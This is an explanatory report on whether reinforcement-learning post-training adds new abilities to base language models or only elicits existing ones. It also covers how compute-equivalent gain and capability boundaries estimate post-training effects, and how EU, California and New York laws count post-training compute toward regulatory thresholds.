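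*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each chain of reasoning several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k. On the stricter measure, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024, but it had little or no advantage on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found correct solutions, and none on Minerva.

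Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems their models solved. The base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. These samples are small, and Wen and colleagues' judge can make mistakes, so the share of lucky guesses at large k remains uncertain. Guessing is unlikely to explain the programming results, because a random program will rarely pass a full set of tests.

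Wen and colleagues also explain how RL can improve reasoning when the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, then gives solutions with correct reasoning an average advantage of +1.46 and those with flawed reasoning −0.36, so training makes correct reasoning more common. This argument is equally consistent with RL eliciting an existing ability and creating a new one, because the model must already produce some correct reasoning.

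### Longer training and better statistics

*ProRL* (2025) argued that earlier RL runs had been too short and narrow, and that longer training on more varied tasks expands what a model can solve. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) independently tested the released ProRL model, along with many other models.

Yang first asked whether the crossings could be due to chance. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang therefore used error bands that cover the whole curve at once, and required evidence that the RL-trained model led its base at small k and trailed it at large k. Yang tested nine public RL-trained models, four of which Yue and colleagues had studied, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. The curves for all four visibly crossed those of their base models between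 k = 25 and k = 74, but only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed Yang's test, and it did so narrowly. No crossing among the nine models remained significant after Yang corrected for the number of models tested.

The token limit also changed the result. At 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR's starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers and DeepScaleR in 12.2%, and the curves did not cross. At 32,000 tokens, the starting model finished far more of its answers and overtook DeepScaleR at large k.

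Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems, none of them in DeepScaleR's training set, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives each RL-trained model's lead over its starting model in percentage points.

| RL-trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Statistically supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
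| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL's longer training therefore did not expand coverage on these problems, though it may have on other kinds of task. All four models started from versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so the table does not show what RL adds to a base model with no earlier post-training.

The small deficit is the net result of losses and gains. ProRL never solved 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once in 128 tries. The net loss implies that it solved about 11 that the starting model never had. Training can also have very different effects on problems that were equally hard for the starting model. Out of 128 tries on each of two AIME 2024 problems, the starting model solved each problem 14 times, while ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

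RL raised the success rate on most hard problems. The losses came from about 3% of problems, on which the trained models usually settled on one wrong answer. Even when Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, it reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts.

Yang compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on the same base, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four variants of GRPO and, separately, on reference solutions to 1,405 problems. The tests used 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts on the hardest. All four GRPO models fell behind the base at around 200 attempts per problem and finished 10 to 17 problems behind, though these final deficits were not statistically significant. The fine-tuned model stayed ahead of the base throughout and finished with a statistically significant lead of 24 problems. The reference solutions gave it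 information that GRPO had to find by trial and error. The GRPO runs lasted only 100 updates, so this experiment does not show what leading developers' far larger runs can do.

### Combining existing skills

RL might also create an ability by teaching a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that such combinations count as new skills and that models can learn them through RL. They test this by having models predict how a transformation changes a string of text.

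*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides more direct evidence because it studies a model whose pretraining data was known exactly. The model was pretrained on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then trained with RL that rewarded only correct final answers. After RL, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts, which fits Li and Liu's definition of creation.

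Other experiments found limits to what RL can add. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve problems with three to five linked parts, but only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model already had each skill separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after RL, models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills but almost always failed when a problem required two together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

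The choice of training problems seems to explain much of this disagreement. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, up from 40.3% with RL on ordinary problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, up from 58.5%. These are average scores per attempt, so they don't show whether the models trained on ordinary problems could have matched these results given more attempts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

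RL can also produce combinations that were not in its training data. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than the training puzzles had, and they used arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. RL thus appears to extend combinations that a model already makes sometimes, but rarely to produce the first one without help.

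### Model size, difficulty and the source of new information

Post-training might seem likely to create abilities for agent tasks, since ordinary text contains few examples of tool use. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks. They gave the base models a simple scaffold with relaxed rules for tool calls, and switched off the post-trained models' thinking mode.

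The effect of post-training on how many tasks a model could solve depended on the model's size. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model did not catch up with its post-trained version within 128 attempts, but the 31-billion-parameter base model overtook its post-trained version after about 3. With 128 attempts, the larger base model solved over 85% of tasks, while its post-trained version solved 56%. Post-training raised the share of tasks the larger model solved every time from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%.

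This pattern is a tendency within the model families tested, and small models were not generally exempt from losses. Oh and colleagues summarise the effect in a "sharpening tax", which compares how much the two models gain from extra attempts. For each model they calculate

S(K) = average of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1), for k from 1 to K − 1,

and subtract the post-trained model's value from the base's. With K = 128, the tax was positive in 36 of 42 comparisons, which included small models. But a positive tax does not prove that coverage fell. If a base solves every task in 10% of tries and the trained model solves every task in 50%, both reach almost 100% within 128 attempts. S(128) is still about 0.08 for the base and 0.02 for the trained model, so the tax is positive simply because the trained model succeeds sooner.

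The difficulty of the problems also matters. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models 224 attempts at each of 100 contest problems, spread over the original wording, paraphrases, translations and versions with different numbers. The table shows the share of problems that each Qwen3 model solved at least once. Li and colleagues made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on R1's solutions, and Alibaba made the released models.

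| Model | Contest | Base | Distilled from R1 | Released by Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AMC 2023 (easier) | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 and 2026 (harder) | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | AMC 2023 (easier) | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 and 2026 (harder) | 55% | 83% | 90% |

The base models could already solve almost every problem in the easier contest, so post-training mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. In the harder contest, post-training made many more problems solvable within the allowed number of attempts, though the base models might have solved some of the problems they missed if given thousands of attempts.

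The higher ceiling came from distillation, since Alibaba also trained its released models of these sizes on outputs from larger models. Li and colleagues tested one RL-trained model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which did no better at large k than their own distilled version of the same base. Yue and colleagues also found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1 had a higher pass@k than its base at every k tested.

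The evidence that post-training adds abilities is strongest when training brings in solutions from a stronger model or rewards combinations of skills that the model has begun to make. When the base model can already solve a problem within a few hundred tries, as in most short RL runs on contest mathematics, most of the gain comes from making existing abilities easier to reach. The same explanation fits LIMA, whose 1,000 examples mainly taught style and format. The evidence about RL comes mostly from fairly short training runs and models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so we can't tell from it how much of the progress of GPT or Claude models comes from added abilities.

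### Why the answer matters to a regulator

If a dangerous ability is latent in a base model, anyone who has the weights and can post-train them may be able to bring it out. The risk therefore begins when the developer releases the base model, even if the chat model looks harmless. Post-training can take little compute compared with pretraining, and R1's took about 5.5% as many chip-hours. A safety assessment should therefore test the base model with many attempts and after light fine-tuning, instead of testing only the finished product.

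If post-training creates the ability, tests of the base model may reveal little about it, and the risk arises with post-training. The company that does the post-training may not be the one that made the base model. A regulator then needs to know about the post-training and see new test results after it.

Distillation blurs this division. The Qwen3-4B base failed more than half of the harder contest problems in 224 attempts, but fine-tuning on R1's solutions let it solve many of them. The ability was new to that base, yet anyone with the base and R1's outputs could add it. The risk from an open base therefore depends partly on which stronger models' outputs are available for fine-tuning.

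Sampling can indicate a latent ability but can't rule one out, so a claim about what a base model can do in thousands of attempts has to be tested with that many. If a base model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. Yang points out that success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 will both usually produce no successes in 256 tries. With 4,096 tries, a model with the higher rate would succeed at least once 98% of the time, and one with the lower rate only 4% of the time.

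### One success in a thousand tries

A rare success matters mainly if someone can recognise it. An attacker can check whether a program breaks into a test computer by running it, so an ability that succeeds once in 1,000 tries is still usable if the attacker can generate and run about 1,000 programs. Real targets are harder, because failed attempts may alert the defender.

Without a checker, the same ability is much less useful. A user with 1,000 proposed laboratory procedures, only one of them correct, would have to try them to find out which one works. Majority voting would not help, because it selects the most common answer and the correct one appears only once. Even a good checker may not be enough. An expert who approves 1% of bad answers would approve about ten incorrect procedures for the one correct one.

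Training can also make a rare success common. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries and generates 16 answers per question, as in R1-Zero's training, about 1.6% of the groups of 16 contain at least one right answer. RL can reinforce those answers, and progress can speed up as they become more frequent. But this method also requires a way to check answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RL with verifiable rewards as limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes learning from demonstrations instead. Someone with expert examples, or access to a stronger model, might therefore make the ability reliable without being able to check the model's own answers.

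When a task has no checker, the success rate on a single attempt better indicates what an ordinary user can do today. The success rate over many attempts is still a useful warning of what users might do later, because a checker, a set of expert examples or a stronger teacher may become available after the developer has released the weights and can no longer recall them.

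## Converting post-training gains into equivalent training compute

Laws measure training compute in operations, while evaluations measure post-training gains in benchmark points. Compute-equivalent gain links the two. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the post-training technique. A better prompt with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 raises the score as much as training with five times the compute would.

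### How the conversion works

The calculation needs several models that differ in training compute but not in much else.

1. Test the models without the technique.
2. Plot their scores against the logarithm of training compute and fit a straight line. Its slope, s, is the number of points that come with each tenfold increase in compute.
3. Apply the technique to one of the models and measure its gain, g.
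4. Find the compute at which the line reaches the improved score, and divide it by the compute the model actually used.

The line is score = a + s × log₁₀ C, where C is training compute. Without the technique, a model would need some larger amount, C′, to score g points more. That requires s × (log₁₀ C′ − log₁₀ C) = g, so

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C = 10^(g/s).

Suppose a technique adds 18 points. The result depends heavily on how fast scores rise with compute:

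| Points per tenfold increase in compute (s) | Compute-equivalent gain for 18 points |
|---|---|
| 18 | 10 times |
| 12 | 32 times |
| 9 | 100 times |

The equivalent increase in training compute is a factor of 10^(g/s), where g is the score gain from post-training in points and s is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in training compute. Halving s squares this factor, because s is in the exponent. The factor is also sensitive to errors in g. If s is 9, measuring g as 21 points instead of 18 raises the factor from 100 to 215.

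The straight line is an approximation, because benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve that changes little near the bottom and near 100%. The same technique can therefore look far more valuable if the tester measures the slope on a flat part of the curve.

Researchers often have too few models to fit a line, but they can still find a lower bound on the gain. If a small model with a post-training technique beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's.

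### The 2023 estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced compute-equivalent gain and applied it to published results, without running experiments of their own. Their survey covers prompts and the software around a model as well as further training, and sorts the techniques into five types. The table gives one example of each. The last two columns show the one-time compute used for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute, and the compute used to produce an answer, as a multiple of the usual amount.

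| Type | Example | Comparison | Gain | Fine-tuning | Each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Helped a 62-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K more than growing to 540 billion did | About 9 | None | Up to 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through possible actions | GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a few-shot prompt on a coding test | Over 10 | None | About 80 |
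| Choosing a solution | A second model that rates 100 answers | A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one on GSM8K | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Better data | Orca, fine-tuned on explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Roughly matched ChatGPT | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

Some of these comparisons are much better than others. The two GPT-3 models belong to one family and trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratio of their compute is the ratio of their sizes. Orca and ChatGPT come from different families, and OpenAI never published ChatGPT's training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it was 4 to 24 times Orca's and used a value in the middle of that range.

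In other cases, the equivalent compute was estimated with the formula. For example, training a model to check each step of a mathematical solution, instead of only the final answer, raised its score by 8 points. Without this technique, a model trained with about 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher than the original. Assuming that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute between the two models, the technique is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

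A similar calculation for LATS shows how sensitive such figures can be to their inputs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent method. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with ordinary prompts, and Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 had used ten times as much training compute. The formula therefore equates the gain from LATS with multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4 had scored 20 points higher instead of 15, the result would have been about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because it rests on two models.

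"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" expresses the gain from a post-training technique as the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques with an estimate had a gain of more than 5 times, and some had more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Epoch AI's summary of the paper puts the usual gain at 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks.

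The low figures for post-training compute date from 2023. Lambert gives a 2026 example in which RL used more compute than pretraining. Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks. When post-training uses that much compute, the compute-equivalent gain overstates the saving. If a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 but doubles total training compute, its advantage over using the extra compute for pretraining is at most about 2.5 times.

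Converting a gain into training compute can also hide a large increase in the computation needed to use the model. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generates many candidate programs and picks a few to submit. A version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. Davidson and colleagues convert this into a gain equivalent to more than 100 times the training compute. But the small model generated a thousand times as many programs, so much of the computation had moved from training to use.

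### Why the multipliers mislead

#### They depend on the task

More pretraining usually improves a model on many tasks at once, whereas post-training often improves only a few. Toolformer's gain on factual questions was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, but it showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it had a translation tool. InstructGPT's gain was equivalent to a more than 3,900-fold increase when people judged how well it followed instructions, the kind of judgement its RL stage had trained it to win, but it showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

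R1 and V3, which share a pretrained base, show the same problem. R1 scored 40.6 points higher than V3 on AIME 2024 and 2.3 points higher on MMLU. If each tenfold increase in compute added 10 points on both tests, R1's compute-equivalent gain would be about 11,500 on AIME and 1.7 on MMLU. Multiplying V3's pretraining compute by those factors gives 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP using AIME and 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP using MMLU. The AIME figure is thousands of times the European Union's threshold and the MMLU figure is well below it, so R1's legal status would depend on which benchmark was used.

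A small amount of training on the test task can also produce a large multiplier by itself, because it can add many points on one benchmark.

#### They do not simply multiply together

Suppose two techniques each add 12 points when used alone, and each tenfold increase in training compute also adds 12. Each technique is then equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. Multiplying the two gains gives 100, but that is right only if the techniques add 24 points when used together. If they partly fix the same mistakes and add only 15, the combined gain is 10^(15/12), or about 18.

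Google made its Minerva models, for example, by fine-tuning PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text, and also tried majority voting. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues calculated from a straight-line fit. The last column is the combined gain divided by the gain from fine-tuning alone.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Added by voting |
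|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 times |
| Science questions from MMLU | 5 | 12 | 2.4 times |
| University course problems | 67 | 2,400 | 36 times |
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | About 700 times |

The multiplier for voting differs between rows even though the procedure is the same, so no single multiplier describes it. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as developers combine more techniques for the same task, but few studies had reported results for techniques both separately and together.

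AlphaCode's developers published results for a model with about a billion parameters as they made six additions in sequence. It solved 6.7% of problems before the additions and 12.2% after all six, although three of them lowered the score slightly when added. A version with 300 million parameters and all six additions solved 7.5%, more than the larger model solved without them, so the additions together were worth more than a sixfold increase in training compute. These results don't show what each addition would have been worth alone, because its effect depended on those already in place.

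#### They fail where scale does not help

The formula's exponent has the slope in its denominator, so the estimate becomes enormous when extra compute barely improves the score. This is probably why Minerva's gain on MATH was estimated at 1.2 million-fold. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. A direct comparison of two models supports only a gain of more than 67-fold from the fine-tuning.

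The conversion gives a meaningless result when a larger model scores lower than a smaller one. Davidson and colleagues calculated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, using models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. Without chain of thought, the larger model scored lower, so the slope was negative. The formula therefore gave a gain of 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute, even though the prompt raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

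Some abilities have no equivalent in pretraining compute. However much pretraining it has had, a language model cannot run code or browse the web without software that lets it do so. Comparing two agent scaffolds would therefore make more sense than comparing an agent with a larger model that has no scaffold.

#### The baseline can be weak

The formula assumes that the models without the technique used their training compute efficiently. Each amount of compute has a best balance between model size and the number of training tokens. PaLM's developers trained all its sizes on the same 780 billion tokens, too few for the largest. Its scores therefore rose less with scale than they could have, which made chain-of-thought prompting look better by comparison.

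Davidson and colleagues repeated that estimate with the 52-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models, which probably had a better balance. Excluding AQuA, the gains on seven benchmarks ranged from 1.2 to 2, compared with about 9 or more in the PaLM comparisons. The newer tests also involved less mathematics, so the balance of training explains only part of the difference.

Selection also raises the estimates. Developers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well. When a benchmark allowed several comparisons, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the one with the highest gain. They consider individual figures noisy and rely more on the overall pattern, which is that inexpensive techniques could match a 10- to 100-fold increase in pretraining compute on some tasks.

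A technique can also help more at one scale than another. Chain of thought hurt many small models and helped large ones, so a multiplier measured on one size may not apply to the next. The multiplier also has two reasonable definitions. Davidson and colleagues measure how much more compute a model without the technique would need to match one with it. The U-PaLM result, in which a model reached PaLM's average score with less than half the compute, measures how much compute the technique saves. The two definitions agree only if the multiplier is the same at every scale.

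### Predicting the upper range from pretraining compute

Calculating compute-equivalent gain starts from a known improvement, but a regulator usually knows the pretraining compute and wants to estimate what later training might achieve.

Researchers can study existing models instead of training a new series. Ruan and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to develop "observational scaling laws". They found that a few underlying factors can account for most of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, but look at high scores instead of average ones.

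One study combined about 5,000 existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, with new tests of another 2,400 models. It matched each post-trained model's score with the pretraining compute of its base. Many models share a base, so one compute value can correspond to a wide range of scores.

For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues then estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. They call this curve a capability boundary. They used the 98th percentile instead of the maximum because a few freak results could otherwise determine the curve. It has the form

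q(C) = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C),

where σ is the S-shaped function used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, y₀ is the lowest score and L is the distance from there to the ceiling. To fit it, they penalise a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below. The best fit therefore leaves about 2% of models above the curve.

The table gives the estimated boundary for a base with 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, about a third of DeepSeek-V3's. The last column shows whether a curve fitted to one period worked for models evaluated in the next.

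| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 82.8% | Mostly |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (hardest problems in the set) | 53.9% | No |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Yes |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six benchmarks, accounting for compute moderately improved the predictions. The S-shaped curve missed the 98% target by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The curve's error in the later period, measured by the penalty used for fitting, was also about 21% lower than the flat line's.

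#### Base scores and post-trained scores

Zhang and colleagues also compared the boundary with the scores of official base models. Base models with more pretraining often scored lower than those with less, while the upper range of scores after post-training rose much more consistently. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the base model's score.

Part of this contrast comes from the method. The formula requires b to be zero or more, so the fitted curve can never fall. A high percentile of many models is also smoother than the scores of individual bases, because one poor recipe has little effect on it. But some of the contrast may be real. A base may score badly because it formats answers wrongly or has had no practice on the task, and some of the developers who post-train it will fix those faults.

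Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

#### Where the boundary moved

Mathematics is the main exception to the stable pattern. Later models exceeded the MATH Level 5 boundary more often than the earlier curve predicted, and the same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval. When Zhang and colleagues applied the leaderboard's curves to their 2,400 additional models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, the curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks. They again failed mainly on MATH Level 5, chiefly among bases with a lot of pretraining.

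In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, between the earliest and latest models in the data. Better post-training is one possible cause, and another is that developers began to train small models on far more text. Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, for which the table gives a boundary of only 54% on MATH Level 5. An estimate from pooled data may therefore be far too low for recent mathematics models.

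Researchers can keep such a curve current without testing every new model. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the full testing budget, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR. They chose models that covered the whole range of compute and were most informative about the curve's shape.

### A joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues treat all post-training as one mixed category. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and RL separately in a controlled experiment. They used chess because a program can check every move and small models can learn to play reasonably well.

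Models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters were pretrained on records of human chess games, then fine-tuned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Models of four sizes were then trained with RL on chess puzzles, starting from several points in pretraining. A model earned a reward only if it played every move of the solution correctly.

The resulting law predicts the share of puzzles a model solves in one attempt:

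R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

L is pretraining loss, C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score a model with loss L reaches when C_RL equals C_ref. The function g gives how many points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds, and depends on the number of parameters, N, and pretraining tokens, T. If f is 40% and g is 5 points for some model, the law predicts a score of 40% with 10²⁰ FLOP of RL and 35% with 10¹⁹.

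Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster during RL. The ranking by loss matched the ranking by score more closely as RL continued, with the rank correlation rising from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 0.99 at 10²⁰. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that compute predicts scores better after post-training than before.

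The law also helps to explain how models with equal loss can have unequal scores. Two models on one base have the same L, N and T, so f and g are the same for both. The predicted gap between them is

g × log₁₀(RL compute of one / RL compute of the other).

If g is 5 points per tenfold increase in RL, a model that had 100 times as much RL as its sibling should score 10 points higher. Pretraining loss determines the starting level and helps predict what RL can achieve, but predicting the final score also requires knowing the amount of RL.

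Shen and colleagues used the law to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. RL was a poor use of compute when the model had too little pretraining. RL did much less for pass@16, which hardly changed in the larger models. More pretraining was often the better way to raise it.

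A smaller experiment with text gave similar results. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mainly on mathematical text, saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion training tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. Versions with lower loss again reached higher scores, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

The law covers a scale far below that of the leading models. Its largest reference amount of RL, 10²⁰ FLOP, is about 1/33,000 of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. It describes the period when scores are still rising steadily, and it worked less well on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered. It also assumes one RL recipe, but developers change the training problems, rewards and fine-tuning data between versions, and any of these changes could raise a score without more RL compute.

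### Why an upper range can miss an individual model

A capability boundary describes a population of models. Of 100 models whose bases were pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP, about 98 should score below 54% on MATH Level 5, provided they resemble the models used to fit the boundary. Individual scores of 5% and 50% would both be consistent with this prediction.

Models built on the same base have the same pretraining compute, so any formula that uses only that value must give them the same prediction. R1-Zero, R1 and V3 share a base, yet R1-Zero and R1 scored about twice as high as V3 on AIME 2024. A correct upper range for models built on that base would have included a score near 80%, but only a test or information about the later training could have shown which of the three had reached it.

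The boundary is set so that about 2% of models exceed it, and these may be the ones that matter most in a safety assessment. Zhang and colleagues warn that the true upper range could be higher if the data contains few models made with the best recipes. A new kind of post-training could also raise the boundary for every base model. Their method would detect such a change only after developers had built more new models above the old curve than expected.

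A boundary fitted in April 2026 could have included the DeepSWE score of DeepSeek's V4-Flash preview, but not the much higher score that DeepSeek got from the same base in July.

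## Counting post-training compute towards a legal threshold

Applying a legal compute threshold requires a single total for each model, and therefore a decision about which computation to count. This decision mattered little when post-training added only a few per cent to pretraining compute. RL can now take more chip-hours than pretraining, so a model whose pretraining compute is well below the threshold may cross it during post-training.

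### What each law counts

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the cumulative computation used for training. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, this covers activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL clearly fits this description, though it is not among the examples.

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with two ways to estimate the total. The architecture-based approach works from the model's design and training data, as C ≈ 6ND does. The hardware-based approach works from the chips:

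C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation,

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. For example, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. The peak must be the one for the number format used in training. Many chips run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so the wrong peak can double or halve the estimate.

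California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. Neither description mentions synthetic data, so whether the compute used to generate it counts is less clear in California than in Europe.

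New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The original version covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. That definition has no cost test, so a model can no longer fall outside the law because cheaper chips kept its training cost below $100 million.

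The amendment also changed which companies have the heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a company now qualifies as a "large frontier developer" by meeting a revenue test instead of a compute test. Training compute still determines whether a model is covered.

In early December 2026, 机器之心 still reported a threshold of 10²⁶ in both states. The stricter rules in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) are recommendations, not amendments. Illinois has also enacted a frontier model law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

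### When another company modifies a model

The European guidelines treat post-training differently depending on who does it. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that anything the original provider does after the main pretraining run is part of the same model's life cycle, even after release. DeepSeek's July 2026 update to V4-Flash would therefore not create a new model under these rules, despite its large gains on agent tasks. The update's compute would presumably be added to the existing model's total.

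A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that their duties are then limited to the modification.

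If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit applies, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

The fixed limit can be much stricter than the main rule. Suppose a company uses 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune that same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP base. If the company knows the base's training compute, it does not become a provider, because it has used only 3% of that amount. If it neither knows nor can estimate the figure, it becomes a provider, because it has used three times the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Publishing a model's training compute can therefore spare other companies some legal duties.

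The one-third rule is meant to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but compute is a poor indicator of such changes. The fine-tuning that turned Alibaba's base model into R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a far stronger reasoner, used less than a tenth of even the lower fixed limit.

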